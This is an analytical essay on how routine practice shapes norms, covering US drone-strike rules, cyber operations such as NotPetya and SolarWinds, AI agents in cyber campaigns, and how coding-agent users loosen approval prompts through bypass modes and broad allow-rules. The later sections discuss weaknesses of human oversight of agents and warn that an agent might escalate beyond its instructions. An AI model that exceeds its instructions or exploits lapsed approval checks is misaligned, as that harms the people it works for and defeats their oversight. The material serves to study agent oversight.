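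The guidance left the agencies that carried out strikes to develop common procedures for assessing near certainty. Those agencies therefore decided much of what "near certainty" meant, as the theory of procedural norms would predict. Trump's rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, subject to approved exceptions, but in the released copy the government redacted how sure officials had to be that the target was present.

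These tests are harder to apply to signature strikes, in which the attackers do not know who the targets are and select them because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (Huelss, 2019) connects the method to metadata, such as records of who called whom and from where. SKYNET, a US surveillance programme, used machine learning to search the records of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for unusual patterns. It flagged Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because his reporting involved travel and calls that looked suspicious.

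Huelss argues that an algorithm's definition of normal behaviour replaced any political decision about who counted as a legitimate target. The Zaidan case supports the narrower conclusion that software generated a suspicion, which people could still have rejected before anyone ordered a strike. The 2013 guidance allowed attacks on targets other than identified individuals, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores. The redactions make it unclear whether a group of unidentified people could also qualify.

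The rules for classifying people as combatants or non-combatants affected both the reported casualties and the near certainty test. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In a footnote to its public summary, the White House denied that all such men were deemed combatants. But under the guidance, anyone the United States could target in national self-defence did not count as a non-combatant, so the test protected fewer people when lawyers interpreted self-defence more broadly.

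The agency that carried out a strike also made the first count of deaths and had to report it to the White House within 48 hours. The government estimated that the 473 strikes killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period. Different definitions and different evidence may each explain part of the gap.

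### The Kabul strike

The best-documented mistaken strike happened in Afghanistan during the American withdrawal. The near-certainty rules did not apply to it because the military treated it as self-defence in a country where its forces were still fighting, but it involved the same problem of identifying a target from the air.

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US personnel followed a Toyota around the city for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing another bomb. They fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of a family home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous".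 New York Times reporters then reconstructed Ahmadi's day, and a week later the military admitted its mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the inquiry. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike. The Pentagon punished nobody. Said recommended that a separate team challenge the evidence before such strikes, that the people watching the target share more of what they see, and that crews check more carefully for civilians, especially children.

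The inquiry confirmed an existing standard by treating the decision as a lawful mistake, despite its terrible result. It also set a stricter standard for people making similar decisions later. The inquiry into one of the 2003 Patriot incidents had a similar result for the crew. According to Huelss, it cleared them because they had followed procedure, although their training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

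The Kabul strike and reporting on other American air strikes led the Pentagon to publish a plan for reducing civilian harm in August 2022. The plan created a centre for civilian protection and extended the idea of challenging assumptions to operations generally. The Pentagon turned much of it into a formal instruction in December 2023. These stricter rules depended on officials' continued support, and in March 2025 news organisations reported that the department was moving to close the offices responsible for the work.

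### Why repetition does not make law

Some scholars think that two decades of strikes changed international law. The strikes could have done so through customary law, which binds states without a treaty and requires two elements. The first is a general practice, meaning that enough states behave consistently. The second, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, is the belief that the law requires or permits the conduct. This second element keeps ordinary habits from becoming law. For example, governments almost everywhere greet visiting presidents with a red carpet, but a government that left it out would be rude without breaking any law.

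A state can break a customary rule without weakening it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. When American officials justified drone strikes as self-defence against imminent threats, they accepted that a state needs such a justification, but they stretched the meaning of "imminent".

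Currier argues that the United States had little success loosening the imminence requirement before 2000, but then combined drone strikes with careful legal argument until a much broader version entered customary law. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, disagrees that targeted killing has met the requirements for customary law. She names only eight states that appear to practise it regularly: the United States and Israel, which account for most of it, and Britain, Turkey, Iran, Libya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. She adds that states have not consistently expressed a belief that it is lawful.

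The disagreement arises partly because many states have never said what they think of targeted killing. Some lawyers interpret this silence as acceptance, while others infer nothing from it. Bode takes it as a sign of uncertainty, which seems the safer reading because a government may stay silent to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, Bode and Huelss (2021) add that even practice that doesn't become law can create grey areas in which states find it easier to justify force.

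American officials also distinguished between what they claimed the law permitted and the limits they set as policy. Under the 2013 guidance, a killing could be lawful and still fail the policy test. Trump's 2017 rules likewise described American restraint as an example to other nations that often went beyond what the law of armed conflict required. The near-certainty standard was therefore a policy that a president could change, while the permission to strike rested on a legal claim that another state could adopt without the restraint.

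### Did the norm against assassination erode?

In Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta argue that the norm eroded as assassination became both routine and more legitimate. Governments made it routine by building it into their bureaucracies, and the United States and Israel made it more legitimate by interpreting self-defence more broadly. The new term "targeted killing" helped by placing the strikes within the vocabulary of armed conflict. Weak protests from other states then made later killings easier to defend.

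Großklaus (2018), in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, agrees that the norm weakened but dates the start of the decline to well before 2001. The "friction" in one of his chapter titles is between two broader sets of norms, state sovereignty and liberal values. The ban on assassination once rested on both, because killing a foreign leader violated a state's sovereignty and treacherous killing was seen as uncivilised. During the Cold War, governments increasingly treated the ban as a matter of sovereignty alone. By the time the United States justified strikes as a way to protect lives, even at the expense of sovereignty, the older moral objection had faded.

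Großklaus cites Israel's killing of the Palestinian leader Khalil al-Wazir in Tunisia in 1988. The UN Security Council condemned the operation by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining, but the resolution did not use the word "assassination". Western representatives spoke about Tunisia's territory, not the method of killing. The missing word is modest evidence that the stigma against assassination was weak, since diplomats often choose language that will attract votes, and Indyk's criticism of Israel in 2001 shows that some stigma remained. Großklaus's account explains why objections were weak after 2001 better than it explains why American policy reversed so quickly.

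A third interpretation is that a norm of preventive self-defence, the use of force before an attack is imminent, may have replaced the old one. Fisk and Ramos (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, describe it as a cascading norm. Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual threshold for a cascade at a third of states, which today would be more than 60, and only eight carry out targeted killings. The killings alone are therefore not a cascade, but the norm could still be cascading, because a government can accept preventive self-defence without ever launching a strike.

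Britain is the clearest case of a state adopting the legal argument along with the practice. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Britain was not then conducting a bombing campaign. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament about the strike within weeks and justified it as self-defence. Britain had an American model to follow, and it justified its strike publicly much sooner than the United States had. *New Technologies and Legal Justification* treats British drone use as a case in which new weapons prompted new legal arguments, which could create new law.

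In *Membership has its Privileges*, Keating (2022) notes that most states barely criticised American targeted killings, but thinks fears of a cascade may be overstated. He distinguishes the international system from a narrower international society, whose members have some protection from such methods. Bode similarly finds that targeted killing has become more acceptable against terrorists and other non-state actors, but not against state officials. She cites the controversy after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, and considers the norm against assassination contested but still largely intact.

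Later events have weakened that conclusion. Duroy and Trenta point out that the joint statement by France, Germany and Britain after Soleimani's death did not mention the killing. In February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and defended the act mainly in moral terms. His killing shows that the protection of state leaders was weaker than the distinction between states and terrorists had suggested. It is not a clean test of what states accept in peacetime, because it was not part of the drone programme and the attack on Iran went well beyond one man.

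### A norm at home, a dispute abroad

The four tests give different results inside the US government and among states. On the spread test, targeted killing is well established in Washington, where presidents of both parties have used it, but only a small group of states practises it regularly. The result on the copying test is stronger than American influence alone would suggest, because the United States had itself taken up a practice for which it had criticised Israel. Britain then made a similar legal argument, though some other states may have bought similar aircraft to deal with their own enemies rather than to follow the American example.

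The hardest test is whether people considered the strikes proper. American officials described them as lawful and necessary, and disagreed among themselves mostly about who could be killed and how sure the attackers had to be. Abroad, reactions depended on the target. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but campaigners objected to the broader practice. A contributor to *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017), from Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons, argued that the use of drones should conform to the law, and that the law should not be changed to fit drones. Article 36 (2018) found no shared expectations about how states should use drones.

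The drone case meets the baseline test within the American government, because the 2013 rules started from existing practice and later presidents started from those rules. No treaty has started from either. The case therefore supports the theory that practice creates norms within one government, where officials share procedures, careers and a chain of command. It gives much less support to the idea that routine practice alone can produce a norm among states, because American officials spent years defending the strikes in public and many governments still withheld their agreement.

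A commercial product can spread a standard more directly than drone policy can, because a company can change a default for all its customers in one release, while a president's guidance does not bind a foreign air force. Customers can also change the setting or move to a competitor, which gives the company evidence of what they will accept. People in Yemen or Pakistan had no such choice about American drones, and most could not read the rules until years after the strikes began.

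## 2007 to 2026: cyber operations, where written norms and conduct diverged

American drone strikes began years before any government published rules for them. In cyber operations, by contrast, where a state enters computers abroad to spy, disrupt or destroy, governments negotiated written norms while their intelligence agencies went on working by other standards. Cyber operations are therefore a harder test of the theory that practice makes norms, because routine conduct had to compete with written norms.

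### Eleven voluntary norms

Governments began serious work on norms for cyber operations after cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Georgieva (2019), in *The unexpected norm-setters*, explains that the United States, Britain and their allies preferred voluntary norms to a treaty because an adversary's compliance would have been hard to verify and a treaty would have limited their own ability to attack.

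The main forum was a United Nations group of governmental experts, separate from the one on autonomous weapons. Its 2015 report listed eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Many are duties to act, such as protecting one's own infrastructure and reporting software vulnerabilities. Fischerkeller (2022), in *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms*, counts only two prohibitions, one against attacking other states' computer emergency response teams or using one's own teams for attacks, and one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure such as power grids. None of the eleven norms forbids espionage.

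Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, thinks the prohibitions missed the conduct that was causing trouble. He knew of no reported attack by a state on an emergency response team, so states could comply with that norm without changing their behavior. He prefers three proposals from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent body, that address what attackers were already doing. The proposals would protect the technical systems behind elections, forbid hijacking the public's devices for botnets (networks of infected machines under one attacker's control), and forbid dangerous tampering with products before they reach customers.

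The next UN group failed to agree on a report in 2017. Russia and China disagreed with Western states about the free flow of information, the law of armed conflict and state responsibility. Later talks made more progress, and all UN members now accept that international law applies in cyberspace, but they still disagree about how it applies.

### Why victims seldom invoked the law

The Tallinn Manual is the most detailed attempt to say how international law applies to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and it has no official force. The first edition appeared in 2013, and a second, covering peacetime operations more fully, followed in 2017.

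In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, Efrony and Shany (2018) investigated whether states had taken up the manual's rules by studying how the governments involved in eleven cyber operations, all later than the first edition, had responded. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Attackers denied their operations or kept quiet. Victims often said little too, and those that accused someone usually avoided naming the legal rule the attacker had broken. For example, after the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, President Obama called it "cyber-vandalism", which is not a category in international law.

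A victim may stay silent because it does not know who attacked, does not want to reveal how it found out, or wants to use the same technique itself, which would make a legal complaint awkward. Georgieva describes this preference for ambiguity as a way for states to gain time to explore what the technology can do. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a victim considers an operation acceptable, and a study of public cases cannot show what governments said to one another in private.

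However, Efrony and Shany also thought that states might look more favourably on a common set of rules as they came to need coordinated responses to attacks.

### Do intelligence agencies set norms?

Georgieva argues that the diplomats overlooked the most important actors, the intelligence agencies. These agencies were probably behind many of the operations that had prompted the talks, but the UN process treated each state as a single unit. She writes that when agencies use a technique routinely, they signal that it is tolerable, even while their own foreign ministries call for restraint.

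Her evidence is Territorial Dispute, a set of software tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in 2017, and researchers in Budapest spent about a year studying it. When NSA operators broke into a computer, the tools searched for traces of 45 kinds of malware so the operators would know who else was there. The researchers identified 23 of the 45, including Russian, Chinese and North Korean malware. If the tools found a match, operators had written instructions to learn more, consult a supervisor or withdraw at once.

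Following earlier work by Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, Georgieva breaks a norm into four parts: a group with a shared identity, a regular behaviour, a sense that the behaviour is proper, and an expectation that others in the group agree. She finds all four here. The NSA assumed that foreign spies would be on the same machines, and it told its staff to act cautiously around them. She argues that the operators would not have needed these instructions if there had been no norm.

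That last step doesn't follow, because an intruder who finds another intruder in a network may leave quietly without believing that either has a right to be there. Withdrawing also protected the NSA's own tools from discovery, as Georgieva acknowledges. The documents come from one agency, so they can't establish what its Russian or Chinese counterparts thought proper. *Unexpected Norms Setters* (2019), a critical review on a cyber policy blog, also disputes her description of the tool.

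The instructions are still good evidence of a procedural norm inside the NSA, and such procedures can matter beyond the agency because little law constrains them. Broeders notes in *Cyber Intelligence and International Security* that international law and diplomacy have traditionally left espionage alone. Agencies have stretched the resulting grey zone to include sabotage and subversion. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* quotes the second Tallinn Manual's position that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method used may.

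### Making norms by acting

In 2018 the United States adopted a strategy of deliberately setting norms through conduct. The military's Cyber Command committed to "persistent engagement", meaning it would operate continuously against adversaries, below the level of armed conflict, instead of waiting to respond to attacks. This included "defending forward", or acting as close as possible to the source of a threat, which can mean inside foreign networks. The command predicted that its activity would "clarify the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in cyberspace".

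*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) explains how that could work, using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling argued in 1960 that enemies can settle on limits through what he called tacit bargaining, without trusting or even talking to each other. Each side acts in a recognisable pattern, so that the other can see what it is holding back from.

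If the United States disrupts every foreign operation it detects against vote-counting systems but allows ordinary spying, a rival learns which operations will make it lose tools and access. A rival that also wants to avoid war then has a reason to leave the voting systems alone. Washington, in turn, learns from the rival's reactions what the rival won't tolerate. After enough rounds, both sides know roughly where the limits lie. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this bounded rivalry an "agreed competition" and expect some of its limits to end up in formal agreements.

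They doubt that negotiation could establish norms first. Their example is the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Evidence of such theft by operatives in China soon reappeared. But Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, use the same period as evidence for diplomacy. Citing officials and the security company FireEye, they credit sustained American political pressure with one of the steepest falls in hostile activity on record. Both accounts can be right if the pressure reduced the theft only for a while.

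Persistent engagement is a deliberate attempt to make norms, whereas nobody set out to make one in the process Bode found in air defence. It also has to work between rival cyber forces, which must infer each other's standards from what they do. Air defence crews share training and commanders, who can correct a misunderstanding.

### Ambiguous signals

Covert operations are hard to interpret. If intruders enter a power company's network and do no damage, the company can't tell whether they were respecting a limit, couldn't get further or plan to return. If the company says nothing, the intruders can't tell whether it accepts the intrusion or never noticed it.

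Healey and Snyder describe a case in which the two sides disagreed about who had acted first. According to American intelligence agencies, President Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he believed that Washington was behind the Olympic doping scandal and the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records. He saw the interference as retaliation, while Americans saw it as an unprovoked attack. They add that agencies of the same government may send conflicting messages. For example, prosecutors may indict foreign hackers for an intrusion that the military regards as normal.

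*Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) supports the strategy but rejects the idea of an agreed competition. Washington had called Chinese theft and Russian election meddling unacceptable, and Miller and Pollard feared that the word "agreed" would imply the opposite. They also point out that governments answer cyberattacks with sanctions, indictments and expulsions, so rivals don't bargain through cyber operations alone. Fischerkeller (2018), a proponent of the theory, had already acknowledged in a longer paper also called *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that states might disagree or be uncertain about which operations were "acceptable".

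He replies most fully in his 2022 article. He argues that cyber forces meet so often that they build up a shared framework for interpreting each other, which a single covert act could never provide. He adds that secrecy helps, because leaders who face no public outrage are freer to back down, and that an operation can be tied to a written norm. In 2020 Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot, then the world's largest botnet, to protect the US election. Fischerkeller thinks a longer campaign of this kind could have enforced the proposed norms on botnets and election systems. But two months later, Trickbot's operators had rebuilt their control system.

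Frequent contact makes a pattern easier to see, but it doesn't reveal the motive, and a rival may hold back only because it fears the response. Tying operations to written norms answers the objection better but also concedes much of it, because the written norm then supplies the meaning that the operation lacks. That brings Fischerkeller close to the Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022), which argued that tacit interaction would not produce common rules without active diplomacy and explicit bargaining.

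The record so far favours the sceptics. Healey and Snyder find no obvious fall in hostile activity after eight years of persistent engagement, and think the consequences of cyber campaigns have worsened. This is stronger evidence against the promise of stability than against the existence of norms, because states can spy on each other more every year and still observe a limit on destruction.

### NotPetya and SolarWinds

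Two Russian operations help to locate that limit. Both began with a compromised software update, and Moscow denied both.

In June 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no practical way to recover their data. It spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. An American government assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military, and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". The United States and European authorities later imposed sanctions, and the United States indicted Russian officers.

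SolarWinds, an American company, makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. The intruders then chose far fewer of them to exploit, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. They stole information and did not set out to destroy anything. In January 2021 four US agencies described the operation as an "intelligence gathering effort".

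In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions in response to both the SolarWinds compromise and Russian interference in the 2020 election. Officials objected to the scale of the compromise and the burden on private companies, and Fischerkeller cites SolarWinds as an example of the product tampering that the Global Commission wanted to forbid. But few governments treated spying on American agencies as wrong in itself. In 2015, after Chinese hackers took the personnel records of millions of US government employees, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

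NotPetya and SolarWinds differ in the victims' complaints, not in Russia's denials, since states deny espionage as readily as sabotage. Victims condemned the NotPetya attack itself for spreading damage indiscriminately, but with SolarWinds they condemned the breadth and method of an activity they practise themselves. A new limit on method may therefore be forming, though one case is thin evidence for it.

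Governments were wary of international law even when responding to NotPetya. The British statement accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty created a specific rule against cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervention in another state's affairs.

The four tests give different results for tolerating espionage and for condemning indiscriminate damage.

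| Test | Tolerating espionage | Condemning indiscriminate damage |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Strong: many states spy and seldom call spying unlawful | Moderate: such attacks are uncommon, but fear of retaliation may explain that |
| Propriety | Moderate: officials treat it as normal but rarely defend their own operations | Strong among the states that condemned NotPetya |
| Copying | Weak: states spied on one another long before computers | Moderate: allies issued joint condemnations, but they also coordinated them |
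| Baseline | Strong: the UN norms leave espionage out | Moderate: the 2015 norm on infrastructure preceded NotPetya and is voluntary |

The baseline result for espionage fits the AutoNorms prediction that an unchallenged practice will reappear in later rules. But tolerance of espionage predates cyber operations, and the agencies stretched it to cover much larger intrusions. The limit on destruction comes more from open condemnation than from routine practice. Persistent engagement passes the spread test only inside the American government, where successive administrations have kept it to varying degrees. American adversaries have given little sign that they accept the limits it was meant to establish.

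### Operations by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes such operations as spreading before governments have agreed how to control them. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI agents for defending networks and disrupting adversaries. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out some of the agents most relevant to cyber operations.

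Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, argues that the UN's voluntary norms and the rule against coercive interference in other states already apply to agents that act online. It adds that states arguably have a duty to take care that agents operating from their territory do no harm abroad. The article is less confident about accountability, because an agent's actions may be unpredictable and are not directly attributable to a state. Csernatoni and Pawlak hold that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy and that the difficulty lies in proving who did what. Their position is the stronger one when a state's own intelligence service launches the agent, because the service is part of the state whatever tools it uses. The accountability gap is wider for agents that private groups run.

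Agents also make tacit bargaining harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that an agent might choose its own targets or escalate beyond its instructions. The victim could then mistake a malfunction for a deliberate change of policy, and the attacking government would have a new excuse that nobody could easily check.

Under one proposal, the European Union would press for explicit limits on autonomous operations against civilian infrastructure, hospitals and systems such as those that control nuclear weapons. High-risk deployments would also require political approval and a written risk assessment. Without such a requirement, the deploying agencies and their suppliers would decide how much an AI agent may do unsupervised, much as the agencies that carried out drone strikes worked out what "near certainty" meant.

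## 2023 to mid-2026: agents ship with approval prompts and users switch them off

Suppliers of everyday AI agents have been making such decisions since 2023, mostly in public. Their first products often asked users for approval. By mid-2026, many users had stopped approving each step individually, and OpenAI had relaxed its default.

### The first defaults

Bypass modes for agents are almost as old as permission prompts. Auto-GPT, one of the first agents built on a large language model, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into steps and carry them out. A developer using the name Significant Gravitas posted it on GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Trends. That spring, its instructions told users to authorise each command by typing "y", or to add a number to authorise several in a row. They also described a bypass mode, called continuous mode, and advised against using it because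 the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

Coding agents from the large companies followed in 2025. Anthropic explained in *Claude Code*, an early guide to the product, that the agent asked before any action that might modify the user's system, such as editing a file. It called this a "deliberately conservative approach to prioritize safety". It also listed four ways to relax the default, including clicking "Always allow" and editing a settings file. Anthropic recommended saving that file with the project to share it with colleagues, so one developer's exceptions could become the whole team's default settings.

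The guide justified Anthropic's default, but a later section, headed "Safe YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), taught people to bypass it with a command that skips every check. Anthropic suggested the command for routine jobs such as fixing style errors. The company warned that the agent could destroy or leak data, and already advised running it in isolation.

The first version of OpenAI's Codex command-line tool also used manual approval. Its default mode, "Suggest", let the agent read files but required approval for all edits and nearly all commands, according to the instructions OpenAI published with the tool. A "Full Auto" mode removed the prompts. OpenAI justified this by cutting off the agent's network access and confining it to one folder.

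By August 2025 OpenAI had made a new setting, Auto, the default for Codex. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) called it "a powerful default". Codex prompted the user only when it needed to leave the working folder or use the network. Auto worked like the setting that OpenAI still recommends for projects under version control. Documentation that OpenAI (2025) updated in October also listed a mode with no sandbox and no prompts as "YOLO (not recommended)".

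Browser agents carried a different risk, because a mistake could immediately cost money or reach other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, released in January 2025. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, asked before placing an order or sending an email, and declined banking transactions. OpenAI said these safeguards kept users "firmly in control". In its safety document for a later version, OpenAI also said the confirmations protected against the model's mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that in the original safety tests Operator made errors on 13% of standard tasks and serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%, and that confirmations cut both rates by about 90%.

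Operator was also designed to ask for approval less often. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quoted instructions requiring the model to confirm before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. A shopper might see one approval request per purchase, while a developer using Claude Code's default could see one for every edit.

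### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic kept manual approval as Claude Code's default until August 2026, so the tool's usage data show how far people moved away from it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could examine the API calls only one at a time, without reconstructing the sessions they came from.

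Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign that users' trust grew steadily. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who kept using the product rather than a change in users' behavior.

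Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run supervise it by stepping in when it goes wrong.

This is only modest evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention, because about nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work but not necessarily watching for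 danger.

The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

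Claude classified each tool call in the API sample from its context, assessing, among other things, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. By its count, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

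Privacy constraints stopped Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data directly. When they checked the method by hand, Claude's judgments that no person was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. For example, it might count a user whose message was in the record only because an agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic cannot see it.

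The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, which helps explain why software engineering made up nearly half of it. Several of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to be security tests rather than real attacks. "Involved in some way" includes much weaker control than approving the action, so the 73% does not show that people approved nearly three-quarters of what agents did.

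### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from the study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it called a significant "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release. If people were giving the same models longer jobs, those models could presumably have handled more autonomy earlier. But long turns are not necessarily successful, so the trend doesn't show how well agents used the extra autonomy people gave them.

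Anthropic did measure success in its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that more autonomy and better results can go together. It does not establish an overhang, because better models could have produced both changes, in which case autonomy kept pace with ability instead of lagging behind it.

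Anthropic also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compares this with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, which undermines much of the contrast. METR measures how long a task would take a human, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. An agent that works quickly might get through five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and few people would leave an agent alone with a live database if it failed half the time.

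The idea of an overhang contains a judgement about acceptable risk, although it sounds like a measurement, because how much autonomy a model "can handle" depends partly on how many mistakes people will accept. It also makes caution look like unused capacity. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly argue that people ask less of AI than it can do. All three companies benefit when people use AI more, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it. Bode and Huelss described how an efficient practice can come to seem like the appropriate one, and a widely accepted claim of overhang could help that happen with agents.

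### How users loosened manual approval

People had practical reasons to want fewer prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) gave an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The sandbox allowed 9,280 to run without a prompt. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, often for something as mundane as a network request. In a later interview study, one software practitioner complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

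Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for what happens next, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company published its fullest figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August announcement that automatic review would replace manual approval as the default on several plans. It was arguing for that change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. The main figures were:

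- Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them before starting work.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run unprompted, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

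Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic contrasts approval prompts with plans to show that people can be more critical when they see something worth reading. But people often reject a plan because they want a different result, while they usually reject a command because they think it is unsafe or unnecessary.

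Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a further reason for the contrast. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using Claude to classify who had made each meaningful decision. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. When people review a plan, they are checking choices they usually make themselves, whereas permission prompts cover choices they have mostly handed over to the agent. Quick approval of those prompts may therefore reflect deliberate delegation as well as fatigue.

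Better evidence of fatigue comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is what fatigue would produce, though the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

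Users' own accounts are similar. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour. But 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

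Allow-rules can remove more protection than users intend. A rule permitting every command that starts with "python" allows almost everything, because Python is a general programming language that an agent can use to delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively turned off the check on commands; in the second, about half had.

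The 62% figure is weaker evidence because it counts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" along with someone who bypasses every check every day. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of routine use. But Anthropic does not report how many of those sessions ran in isolated environments, where it recommends bypass mode, or how many started that way because of a setting someone had saved months earlier.

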